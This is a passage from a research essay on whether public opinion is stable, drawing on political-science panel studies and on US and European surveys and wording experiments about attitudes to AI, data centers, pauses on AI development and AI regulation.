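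A person might have ten considerations about slowing AI down, six in favour and four against. If they answer from the first one that comes to mind, they will favour slowing down 60% of the time. The chance that they give the same answer in two interviews is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, close to the 50% chance that two coin flips match. If the considerations are split nine to one, the chance is 82%.

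This would also explain why well-informed people give steadier answers. A well-informed Republican hears arguments from both parties but keeps mostly the Republican ones, so almost any sample of them leads to the same answer. A less informed Republican keeps some from each party, so the answer depends more on which arguments are sampled.

Converse had considered whether the people who answered as if tossing a coin might really be torn. He thought this absurd for the private business question, because one group would have had to be certain and everyone else evenly torn, with nobody in between. He admitted that he couldn't rule it out for the other questions, where people might range from certain to torn.

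Random answers to a yes-or-no question push a poll's result towards 50% and carry no information. But if people are sampling from mixed considerations, the result reflects the balance of those considerations across the public, even though many individuals would answer differently next month. The result also shifts when the news introduces new considerations.

Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, still defends the three steps but thinks the book exaggerated how much of public opinion they explain. He says leaders can't easily shape some attitudes, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. He was also troubled by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that people adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when they vote. Zaller suspects that many opinions of this kind are "more than non-attitudes, but less than real demands". Support for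 slowing AI down could be like this, since people favor the idea when pollsters suggest it but rank it low when choosing between policies.

### Averaging many questions

If careless ticks and vague wording cause most of the instability, averaging answers to several questions should give more stable results, because the errors partly cancel out. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as economic policy, and found stable views across most of the public. Freeder and colleagues found the same effect in an American panel from 1972 to 1976, where averaging four economic questions raised the correlation over time from 0.43 to 0.61.

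Averaging answers reduces randomness, whatever its source. If 30% of people always took the same side, left or right, on every economic question and the other 70% tossed coins, the correlation between two interviews would be 0.30 for one question, 0.63 for the average of four questions and 0.91 for the average of 25. The coin-tossers' averages would bunch up in the middle, so the people with opinions would account for nearly all of the correlation. A high correlation for an average of many questions is therefore compatible with most people having no opinions.

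A long scale also measures a broad leaning rather than a view on any one policy. A person can be consistently left-wing on economics and still have no opinion on a particular tax. This is a serious limitation for surveys about AI, because a legislator usually wants to know what the public thinks of a specific law.

### Knowing what goes with what

Another way to decide between the accounts is to compare people who know more with people who know less. If bad questions cause the instability, both groups' answers should be about equally unstable. Earlier studies compared people by general political knowledge and found mixed results, and the differences were often small.

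Freeder and colleagues suspected that these studies had measured the wrong kind of knowledge, so they tested whether people knew where the parties stood on each issue. The surveys had asked people to place themselves and the presidential candidates on the same scales, and a person passed if they put the Democrat to the left of the Republican in both interviews. In the 1972–76 panel, people who passed on more issues had much steadier views, even when their answers to the four economic questions were averaged.

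| Issues on which the person placed the candidates correctly | Share of people | Correlation between 1972 and 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.79 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.88 |

General political knowledge made far less difference in the same panel. The correlation was 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth and 0.67 in the most. Averaging more questions also did little for people who couldn't place the candidates at all, though it should have revealed any steady attitudes hidden by bad questions.

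Freeder and colleagues found that the same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if they knew the parties' positions on it. So people who place the candidates correctly probably don't give more stable answers mainly because they are more careful with surveys. The result held up in a British panel when the researchers measured knowledge and stability in different waves. This makes it unlikely that the main explanation is people picking a side at random and then assuming that their party agrees, which would make them look knowledgeable.

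They used the same figures to estimate how many people have stable views, counting groups with a correlation of at least 0.70 as moderately stable. In the table, that was the 28% who got three or four issues right. Across the American panels, the share ranged from 25% to 50%. They lowered this range to between 20% and 40% because knowledge helped mainly when people agreed with their own party, as 70% to 80% of those with the knowledge did. On some issues, such as abortion and marijuana, people who disagreed with their party also had stable views.

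The step about agreement is weaker than the rest. Imagine a party with 100 supporters, of whom 90 firmly back its position and 10 firmly oppose it, and everyone ticks the wrong box 10% of the time. In the first interview, 18 people seem to disagree with their party, but half of them actually agree with it. In the next interview, only 50% of these 18 will seem to disagree again, while 89% of those who seemed to agree will seem to agree again. People who disagree with their party would therefore look much less stable, even though nobody had changed their mind. This could explain part of the gap, so the true share of people with stable views may be above 20% to 40%.

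People who know little about politics also have some real opinions. Even those who placed the candidates wrongly on every issue had a correlation of 0.36, whereas random answers would have produced one close to zero. In another American panel, the least knowledgeable fifth of the public had a correlation of 0.22 on single economic questions. On a scale combining 25 of them, it rose to 0.52, compared with 0.86 for the most knowledgeable fifth.

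Bad questions can't fully explain why people's answers change. A single question about party membership gets answers as stable as scores on a 25-question policy scale, and politicians' answers to identical questions are much more stable than the public's. Zaller's account fits the evidence best because it allows for people who are almost certain, people who are almost guessing and everyone in between. But it is also the most flexible account, and it would be hard to prove wrong because nobody can directly count the considerations in a person's head.

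The share of people with stable views also changes over time. In Britain it was about 60% in the mid-1990s and fell to about 40% later in the decade, as the differences between the parties shrank. In the United States the parties have moved apart, and Freeder's doctoral dissertation, *Party Placement Knowledge and the Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, presents evidence that considerably more people know the parties' positions than in the 1970s. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, argue that descriptions of the public's views as unstable and incoherent are exaggerated and out of date.

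### Schooling and political knowledge

The claim exempts the highly educated, but most of this research groups people by political knowledge. Converse sometimes used education as a convenient proxy for it, but warned that the match was imperfect.

Studies of schooling itself disagree about whether it goes with more stable views. Zingher's *Those with more education are more likely to have stable political views* (2023), the LSE analysis, found that people with degrees had the most stable views, though views were reasonably stable in every educational group. Graduates' views were also the most extreme. The analysis used American panel surveys in which people were interviewed two or four years apart, and it combined several questions into measures of economic and social attitudes.

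DeJong (2023), in *Trying to predict political outcomes?*, describes a study led by the social psychologist Felicity Turner-Zwinkels that followed people for six months in the United States and a year in the Netherlands. In both countries, people who strongly saw themselves as being on the left or the right had steadier attitudes. Strong attachment to a party went with steadier attitudes only in the Netherlands. Education, age, income and interest in politics made no significant difference to how steady people's attitudes were.

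The length of the studies may explain some of the disagreement. Most people don't have much time to change their answers over a few months, so there is less instability for education to explain. In one of Freeder and colleagues' panels, which lasted less than four months, everyone's views were steadier than in the others, and the gap in stability between people with the most and the least knowledge of party positions was smaller.

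Schooling probably matters mainly because it helps people learn which positions go together. When Freeder and colleagues compared the two kinds of political knowledge using single questions, knowing the parties' positions predicted stability about seven times as strongly as general knowledge. They didn't make this comparison with years of schooling. According to *Party Placement Knowledge and the Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, the usual measure of knowledge of party positions seems to underestimate what people with less education know, so the real difference between educational groups may be smaller than it looks.

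The most favourable evidence for the claim is Zingher's, and even there the difference between educational groups is one of degree.

### Whether stable opinions are more principled

Stable opinions among well-informed people may not come from reasoning. Zaller looked at the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey. Among those who wanted higher taxes on the rich, 84% wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest. The two issues have no obvious logical connection, and he suspects people picked up both positions from their party. He accepts that the figures alone can't rule out that people reached these positions by reasoning from their own values.

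Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, tested this with panels of about 21,000 people in Germany and 1,300 in the Netherlands. Dias called an opinion principled if it matched the person's basic values, which were concern for others and "conservation" (security, order and tradition). For example, someone who cares a lot about the welfare of people unlike themselves holds a principled opinion if they want to make asylum easier to get, and an unprincipled one if they don't.

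Principled opinions were somewhat more stable. In the Netherlands, 84% of them stayed on the same side from one wave to the next, compared with 71% of unprincipled ones. But agreeing with one's party mattered much more. In Germany, it made an unprincipled opinion about 26 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side. Matching the person's values added only about 7 points when the person disagreed with their party, and 2 points when they agreed.

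Dias found much the same among the most educated third of each panel. Educated people were more likely to hold principled opinions, but party agreement still better predicted whether they kept them. This fits poorly with the reasoning reading of the claim, under which educated people should keep their opinions because they have worked them out.

People may have chosen their party because of their values, so agreeing with it could partly reflect principle. Dias considers this unlikely to explain much, because supporters of different parties in these countries had fairly similar values. Mistaken ticks are a problem here too. Dias took a party's position to be whatever most of its supporters favoured, so an unusually large share of the people who seemed to disagree with their party would have ticked the wrong box. The advantage of party over values is probably real, but smaller than 26 points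 against 7.

Dias also questions whether principled opinions should be stable. Someone who values security may want more defence spending until the government has raised it a lot, and then think a further increase would provoke a rival. Likewise, a person who wanted AI development to slow down might change their answer after a strict safety law passed, and in a panel study that change would count as instability.

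## Whether individuals keep the same view of AI over time

Americans' general views of AI seem to be about as steady as their views on older political subjects. The best evidence comes from a panel run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which asked the same people the same questions about AI twice in 2026. It interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Of the first group, 1,241 (93%) took part again.

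*Institutions of Democracy National Panel* (Su, Boote and Olzinski, 2024) describes how the survey firm SSRS built the panel from a random sample of US addresses. SSRS made a special effort to recruit groups that surveys often miss, such as adults who hadn't finished high school. But only about 20% of the 1,620 people in the first survey, in May 2024, had no more than a high school education, compared with 36% of adult citizens. Weighting closes most of that gap. However, people who still answer questions about politics two years later are probably more interested in public affairs than average, which could make the panel's views look more stable than the public's.

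| Question | Correlation between spring and summer | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| How often they had used AI in the past month | 0.66 | 1,237 |
| AI's impact on the US over the next ten years | 0.64 | 1,089 |
| How much they had heard, read or seen about AI | 0.56 | 1,240 |
| Support for or opposition to new data centers in their area | 0.55 | 1,241 |

### What a correlation of 0.64 means

If everyone had guessed, the correlation for AI's expected impact would have been about zero. It was 0.64, but it is harder to tell from this how firm the public's views are. In the model of attitude plus error, the correlation is reliability multiplied by stability, and separating the two requires a third wave. Reliability and stability could both be 0.80, in which case some people really did change rank over the four months. Reliability could also be 0.64 and stability 1.00, in which case nobody changed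 rank and all the movement was error.

Neither number can be above 1, so neither can be below 0.64. Error therefore made up at most 36% of the variance in people's answers, unless many of them remembered and repeated what they had said in the spring.

Some of that error could still be guessing. The correlation would also be 0.64 if 64% of people had fixed opinions and the other 36% picked an answer at random each time, with the same spread of answers as everyone else. If the guessers stayed closer to the middle and their answers had half the variance, they could make up about 53% of the panel. So the panel doesn't strictly rule out that most people answer at random, but this scenario requires everyone else to be perfectly consistent, which seems very unlikely.

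The 0.64 correlation probably overstates the stability of people's views a little, because it leaves out 152 panel members. Most likely these were people who said "not sure" in at least one wave, since 9% did so in the spring and 8% in the summer. They are also the people most likely to have had no view. If they had all been made to choose and had guessed, the correlation would have been about 0.56. Nobody answered "not sure" to the question about data centers, so the gap between the two questions may come mainly from how undecided people were handled.

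People's reports of their own behaviour were barely more stable than their opinions. The correlation for AI use was 0.66. Some people's use may have changed, and the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. The answer options were also vague, and people could differ on what counts as "a few times" or "many times". The correlation therefore doesn't mean that a third of Americans don't know whether they use AI. Reported opinions about AI can also vary because people change their minds or because the answer options are vague.

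### Steady totals and individual change

Overall, expectations about AI's impact barely changed. The share expecting it to be negative was 41.9% in the spring and 39.5% in the summer, a difference well within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) calls this the largest shift on any AI question in these surveys.

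Many people changed their answers about AI's expected impact, even though the total stayed steady. Annenberg also published the average change in each person's own answer, with a margin of error. That margin widens as more people switch in either direction, so it can be used to estimate the number of switchers. The estimates assume that weighting widened these margins as much as it widened the margin for the whole survey.

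| Answer | Gave it only in the summer | Gave it only in the spring | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact will be negative | 13% | 14% | −1 |
| Opposes data centers nearby | 19% | 7% | +12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 15% | 12% | +3 |
| Government has done too much | 6% | 6% | −1 |

On each of the first three questions, about a quarter of the panel changed their answer. The changes on AI's impact nearly cancelled out, as they would if people had lasting attitudes but answered somewhat carelessly. The changes on data centers mostly went in one direction. Guessing can't produce a shift like that when opinion starts out close to evenly split, so a sizeable part of the public must have responded to something.

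The few people who thought the government had done too much seem to have the least stable views. Only 8% gave this answer in each wave, and most who gave it in the spring seem to have dropped it by the summer. In the first wave, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the answer was most common, at 12%, among people who expected AI's impact to be very negative. Some of them may distrust the government as much as they distrust AI, but others probably misread the question, and such mistakes can easily make up most of a small group in a poll.

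The more common answers were more consistent with each other. Among people who expected a very negative impact from AI, 83% thought the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one.

### How a whole public can move together

Opinion can shift a long way while the test-retest correlation stays high, because a correlation compares each person with the average for that wave. Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from strong support for a local data center to strong opposition. A proposal for one nearby then moves everyone one point towards opposition, except the person already at 5, so the scores become 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The share opposed has risen from 40% to 60%, but the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.97.

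The actual correlation for data centers was 0.55, so people's views didn't all change by the same amount. Careless answers explain some of this variation, and building plans affect some places much more than others. But opposition rose by between 8 and 16 points in every age group, and it rose among both Democrats and Republicans. Nearly all of the increase was in strong opposition, which went from 31% to 44%.

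Annenberg mentions protests in dozens of states and a pause on permits for large data centers in New York and Texas. These are plausible causes, though we can't tell from the panel which news people had seen. A general dislike of AI doesn't seem to be the main cause. Heavy AI users were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country (29% against 54%), but they opposed local data centers almost as often. People's AI use in the spring also didn't predict whether they opposed data centers in the summer.

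The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, a separate survey of 3,200 adults, found that 65% opposed data centers in their area. It reports a sharper change, with support falling from a little under half to about 20% in six months. Part of that drop may come from comparing answers to different questions. Annenberg's survey, which let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, had already found only 21% support in the spring.

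Comparisons between groups can also suggest changes of mind that never happened. In the Annenberg surveys, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact rose from 46% to 54% among people who hadn't used it in the past month, while it fell among light and heavy users. But the non-users weren't all the same people in both surveys, since there were 195 in the spring and 253 in the summer. Someone who already disliked AI in March and then stopped using it would have made non-users look more negative and users less so.

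### Panels in Europe

*Self-determination and attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Bergdahl, Latikka and colleagues, 2023) followed Finnish adults for a year, from 2021 to 2022. Participants rated 20 statements, such as "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous", on a seven-point scale. Of the 1,226 people who took the first survey, 828 took the second. Average scores hardly changed, going from 4.20 to 4.15 for positive attitudes and from 3.80 to 3.74 for negative ones.

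Individual scores moved more. The size of the changes implies test-retest correlations of about 0.72 for positive attitudes and 0.66 for negative ones. These scores average many statements, so they should contain less measurement error than answers to a single question. Reliability, estimated from how consistently people answered related statements within each survey, was about 0.92 for the positive statements and 0.88 for the negative ones. Dividing the correlations by these reliabilities to correct for measurement error gives stabilities of about 0.78 and 0.75, so some people probably changed their views relative to others.

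People who came to feel more in control of the technology they used, or closer to other people through it, also became more positive about AI. Random error alone wouldn't produce this link. However, someone in a good mood on the day of the second survey might have answered all the questions more positively, so the link doesn't prove that feeling in control changed anyone's mind about AI.

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, gave 150 German students the same 12 statements twice, about 31 days apart, and found a correlation of 0.80 between the two sets of answers. Adjusting for a reliability of about 0.90 gives a stability of 0.89, which is surprisingly low for a single month. If attitudes kept drifting at that rate, stability after a year would be about 0.25, far below the Finnish figures.

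The better explanation may be that people's answers fluctuate from week to week around a lasting attitude, although the students may instead have been less settled than Finnish adults. The correlations in Converse's panel also hardly fell over time. He took this as a sign that people were guessing, but mixed feelings of the kind Zaller described would produce the same pattern.

The year Bergdahl and colleagues studied ended before ChatGPT came out, but *A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (2025) covers 2021 to 2024. It was also done in Finland, and it asked about 12 uses of AI, from medicine and traffic to dating services and political decisions. Again, people became more positive when technology made them feel more connected to others. Feeling in control of the technology mattered only for some uses. People who believed that they controlled their own lives were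 more favourable to AI in medicine and the defence forces in particular. So different things seem to influence people's views of different uses, and a person's overall opinion of AI could stay the same while their opinion of AI in hospitals changes.

The size of this panel is uncertain. The study reports 1,226 participants and 4,904 observations, exactly four per participant. Bergdahl and colleagues also started with 1,226 Finns in 2021, but a third of them dropped out within a year. If the two samples are the same, the 4,904 observations must include missing or estimated answers.

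Newer panels have enough waves to separate measurement error from real change. WorkAI (2026) has surveyed Finnish workers four times, most recently between February and April 2026, when 1,437 people took part, or 68% of the original sample. IWM, a German research institute, has run six waves in a single year for *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) uses three waves from six European countries to study trust. Such panels could show whether people's views became more stable or less so as AI became part of ordinary life.

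### Comparison with established issues

A correlation of 0.64 over four months is lower than the correlation for party loyalty in Converse's panel, which was above 0.70 over two years. It is higher than the 0.43 that Freeder and colleagues report for single questions on economic policy, but their figure covers four years.

The General Social Survey is a fairer comparison. Hout and Hastings estimated a median reliability of 0.66 for its attitude questions, and few of their two-year stability estimates were below 0.80. If change is spread evenly over the two years, a typical question would have a four-month correlation of about 0.64 to 0.66, almost the same as the figure for AI's expected impact.

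*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) also retested these questions directly, after two weeks. The average correlation was 0.70 for seven questions on race and immigration, 0.75 for nine on gender and family, and 0.90 for five on suicide. These are latent correlations, which are usually somewhat higher than ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that some participants remembered their first answers, which is much less likely after four months.

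| What people were asked about | Time between surveys | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Race and immigration, single questions | 2 weeks | 0.70 |
| Gender and family, single questions | 2 weeks | 0.75 |
| AI, average of 12 statements (Stein and colleagues) | 1 month | 0.80 |
| AI's impact on the US, one question | 4 months | 0.64 |
| Local data centers, one question | 4 months | 0.55 |
| Typical General Social Survey attitude question | 4 months | 0.64–0.66 (estimate) |
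| Positive attitudes to AI, average of 12 statements (Bergdahl and colleagues) | 1 year | 0.72 (estimate) |
| Negative attitudes to AI, average of 8 statements | 1 year | 0.66 (estimate) |
| Economic policy, single questions | 4 years | 0.43 |

Answers to single questions are noisy even when people are asked about themselves. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports a retest of 13 statements about how carefully people check and question what AI tells them. After two weeks, agreement between the two sets of answers ranged from 0.36 to 0.64 for single statements, and the correlation for all 13 together was 0.65. Answers to the Annenberg question about AI's impact were as consistent after four months as answers to the most consistent of those statements were after two weeks.

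So opinions about AI in general don't appear to be less stable than opinions on other subjects. This is a little surprising for such a new subject, but the question about AI's impact is broad enough that people can answer it from a lasting feeling about technology or the country's direction, without having thought much about AI.

Views on particular dangers could be much less stable. One of the eight negative statements on the Finnish scale is that AI "might take control of people". A person could change their mind about that statement and still have the same total score. Steady scores are therefore weak evidence that people have steady views on losing control of AI, and even weaker evidence that they have steady views on extinction.

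### Differences by education

There is very little evidence on whether educated people hold steadier views about AI than others. Annenberg broke its answers down by party, age and AI use, but not by education. Stein and colleagues retested only students. The best guide is still the research on other political subjects, which found that graduates' views were either modestly steadier than other people's or no steadier.

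*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. It asked about seven decisions that AI might make, such as whom to invite to a job interview or whether to release a prisoner. The two samples were separate, so the survey shows how overall opinion changed but not how individuals' views did. Averaged over the seven decisions, the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%.

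In the months after ChatGPT came out, graduates' average acceptance of AI stayed about the same, while people with less education became more critical. This is some evidence against the idea that only educated people respond to new information. But individual graduates may have changed their views even though the average was steady.

The difference between the groups may also be partly chance. After adjusting for age, gender and other characteristics, graduates scored higher than people with an intermediate education by 0.04 points on a five-point scale in 2022 and by 0.15 points in 2023. The gap grew by about 0.11 points, which is less than the margin of error of roughly 0.17.

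ChatGPT may also have changed what people pictured when they heard "artificial intelligence". The survey's instructions were to think of existing systems, such as Siri and Amazon's recommendations, and not of Skynet from the *Terminator* films. Baumann and colleagues accept that some people may have imagined something more powerful anyway. Someone who pictured a shopping website in 2022 and a chatbot in 2023 might have gone from comfortable to uneasy about AI, even if their feelings about each had not changed.

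## How question wording, information and events change answers about AI

Pollsters can measure how much wording matters with a split-sample experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. The groups are alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. People who answer at random shouldn't react to the change at all, and people with firm views should react very little.

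In April 2023, YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development on 1,000 Americans. More than 1,000 technology leaders had recently signed an open letter calling for the pause. One group saw only the question. Another first read about the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The last group also read that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened AI's benefits.

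| Poll and version | Support a pause | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, second poll, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll, letter only | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll, letter and critics | 60% | 20% |
| YouGov, first poll, letter only | 69% | 13% |
| Rethink Priorities, both sides and a neutral option | 51% | 25% |

Mentioning the critics made almost no difference, although each group had only about 330 people, so a gap of up to 7 points could be chance. Support was 8 points higher when YouGov asked 20,810 adults the letter version, with identical wording, earlier that month. This may be because the letter was fresh news then. People in the later poll had also just rated nine ways humanity might end, so AI may have looked like one danger among many.

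Rethink Priorities found the lowest support. It wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed, which sounds weaker than "more than 1,000". Even in its survey, supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one.

### Names, time limits and answer options

In a national survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, published in 2019, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe varied the name of the technology. 84% agreed that AI "requires careful management", 82% agreed about robots and 82% about AI and robots together. Agreement was probably high because few people would want a new technology managed carelessly. But people understood the terms differently. Only 36% thought that Google Search used AI, while 52% of a separate group thought it used automation. For industrial robots, the figures were 40% and 65%.

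Describing AI in human terms also seems to have little effect on people's answers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Some versions described how the systems "think and make decisions", and others described the "mechanisms behind them". On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions, at least straight after reading.

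People can also ignore a detail that ought to matter, such as the time frame of a forecast. Zhang and Dafoe asked separate groups whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated in 10, 20 or 50 years. Agreement was 21%, 22% and 22%. These answers look more like a general feeling about AI and jobs, though people may expect the same balance at every date. When Rethink Priorities asked the same people about extinction by AI over two periods, the share who thought it at least moderately likely rose from 9% within 10 years to 22% within 50. Those respondents could see both time limits, so they had a reason to pay attention to them.

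In YouGov's poll, which specified no time frame, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. Answers also depend on the verb. YouGov found 46% at least somewhat *concerned* about that possibility, but when Rethink Priorities asked how much people *worried* in daily life about any negative effects of AI, 72% answered only a little or not at all.

Naming a danger in a poll raises concern about it. YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race before naming any causes, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also be concerned about it ending at all, so many people must have formed or changed their answer when they saw the words "nuclear weapons". A quarter were concerned about an alien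 invasion, which suggests that people readily say they are concerned about a danger when a poll lists it.

The order of questions had less visible effect. In its first poll, YouGov asked about the pause and about AI overtaking human intelligence before asking about extinction, and critics complained that this primed people to worry. For the second poll, it moved the pause question to the end, dropped the one about intelligence and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls, 46% of respondents were concerned. YouGov made all these changes at once, and their effects could have cancelled out, so this is weaker evidence than randomising the order would provide.

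The neutral option in Rethink Priorities' poll doesn't seem to have drawn many people away from supporting the pause. In that poll, 20% chose the neutral option and 4% didn't know, while in YouGov's version without arguments, 21% neither supported nor opposed a pause. The neutral group may mostly be people who would otherwise have said they weren't sure.

The polls disagree far more on whether AI will do more good or harm. A Monmouth University poll in January 2023 found that 9% expected more good, 46% equal amounts and 41% more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good, 19% equal amounts and 31% more harm. Rethink Priorities offered finer answers such as "much more good", which would let people with a slight leaning avoid the middle answer but shouldn't reduce the share expecting harm. Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves"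 may have frightened some people. The samples also differed, and no one has measured how much each of these differences mattered.

Pew Research Center shuffles "more excited" and "more concerned" but always puts "equally" last. This keeps answer order from biasing the comparison between excitement and concern, but some people may pick the middle answer because of its position. Leaving out "not sure" can affect results even more, because it hides how many people are unsure. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% answered too little, 8% too much and 26% about right, leaving only 1% outside those three answers. In the 50-state survey, about a third of respondents were unsure on a similar question.

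### The tendency to agree

Some people agree with almost any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect in human surveys. In European surveys about science, *Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019) found that agreement was typically more common than disagreement, whichever view the statement expressed. The direct test is to give half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite, but nobody seems to have published one with statements about AI.

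Some people may agree with survey statements out of habit. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 49% of people who had read no arguments agreed that the US should invest more in military AI even if this worsened an arms race with China. Almost as many agreed that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages. Fewer than one in six disagreed with either statement. People could want both, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same result. The habit can't be overwhelming, because 49% disagreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, while 27% agreed.

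In a related 2025 experiment, Rethink Priorities gave about 1,400 people a statement of concern about AI problems such as biased algorithms and privacy. A similar number saw a version that put these concerns ahead of "speculative" risks. Adding this comparison lowered average agreement from 1.4 to 1.0 on a scale from −3 to +3. People who agreed with either version also tended to agree that AI posed severe dangers, so most of them were probably worried about AI in general rather than choosing between the two kinds of risk.

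### Naming a use

Answers vary much more when pollsters name a specific use of AI. Annenberg found that 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, 19% on the economy and 5% on relations between the US and China. In the Swiss surveys by Baumann and colleagues, acceptance of AI fell significantly for four of the seven decisions after ChatGPT came out. Each person rated several uses, so these are not split samples. But if everyone answered at random, medical research and relations with China would get the same score, so a good part of the public must be distinguishing between them.

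### Pauses and rules when people must choose

Polls showing large majorities for regulation are easy to distrust because most don't mention its downsides. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

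Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed. All three results fit one ranking, with standards first, a ban second and no rules last, so the drop isn't a sign of fickleness. Similarly, 57% would ban a local data center if the alternative was to build it under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative had safeguards. A poll that offers only a choice between a ban and no rules will therefore make the public look keener on bans than it is.

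The question's wording favored the standards. Their description included preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the option of no regulation left all responsibility with users. Across eight ways of asking about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The group also found that 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Subtracting ten points for people's tendency to agree with survey statements would still leave 76%.

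Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a more demanding method called a conjoint experiment. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People picked one from each pair, so nobody had to say outright that they cared about safety.

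Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. If Lundgren and Tallberg drew the features independently, both proposals had the same aim in roughly half of the pairs, and the safety proposal won about 62% of the rest. That is a clear preference, but a much narrower margin than 78% to 8%. Some people must have preferred innovation, cared more about who was in charge, or picked carelessly.

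The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, more modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. The preference was about equally strong for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. People favoured government control of AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference about who should control it in workplaces. Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put somewhat less weight on safety and more on government control than others did.

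Opponents of regulation mention competition with China more than any other drawback. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead. A different poll by the same firm a year earlier found that most voters wanted to keep that lead, so indifference to China doesn't explain their preference for safety.

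The America's New Majority Project found more movement. It asked people about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then repeated the question. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits. Some of those who switched may have guessed what the pollster was after, and no comparison group answered twice without the prompt.

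Zhang and Dafoe compared groups given different arguments. Everyone first read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read an argument for staying ahead, others a warning about war, and others a warning about the risk to humanity as a whole, quoting Stephen Hawking. Support for military investment stayed between 46% and 50% in every group, and support for cooperation between 46% and 51%. With about 500 people in each group, none of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce. The opening statement about an arms race may already have had most of the influence on answers, since even the control group read it.

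China matters more for *how* to regulate AI. When Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 whether the US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, 51% favored coordination and 49% preferred acting alone. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred acting alone. Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents had no clear preference either. In message tests by Engagious (2026), some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the US regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

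### What arguments do to views on AI risk

Hou and colleagues also gave a separate group three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a claim that it might soon rival nuclear weapons in power. The 97 people who passed a reading test came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The evidence for this change was very strong, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning that the data were that many times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. (This measures how sure we can be that there was a change. It doesn't measure how big the change was.)

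The readers also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, though the questions before and after differed, which could explain some of the change. The evidence leaned towards little or no change in their views on responsibility for harm and the replacement of workers, and was inconclusive on loss of human control. So the readers didn't become more negative about everything, as they might have if they were trying to please the researchers.

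In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people forget present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK. Concern about present harms stayed high even after people read dramatic warnings about the long term.

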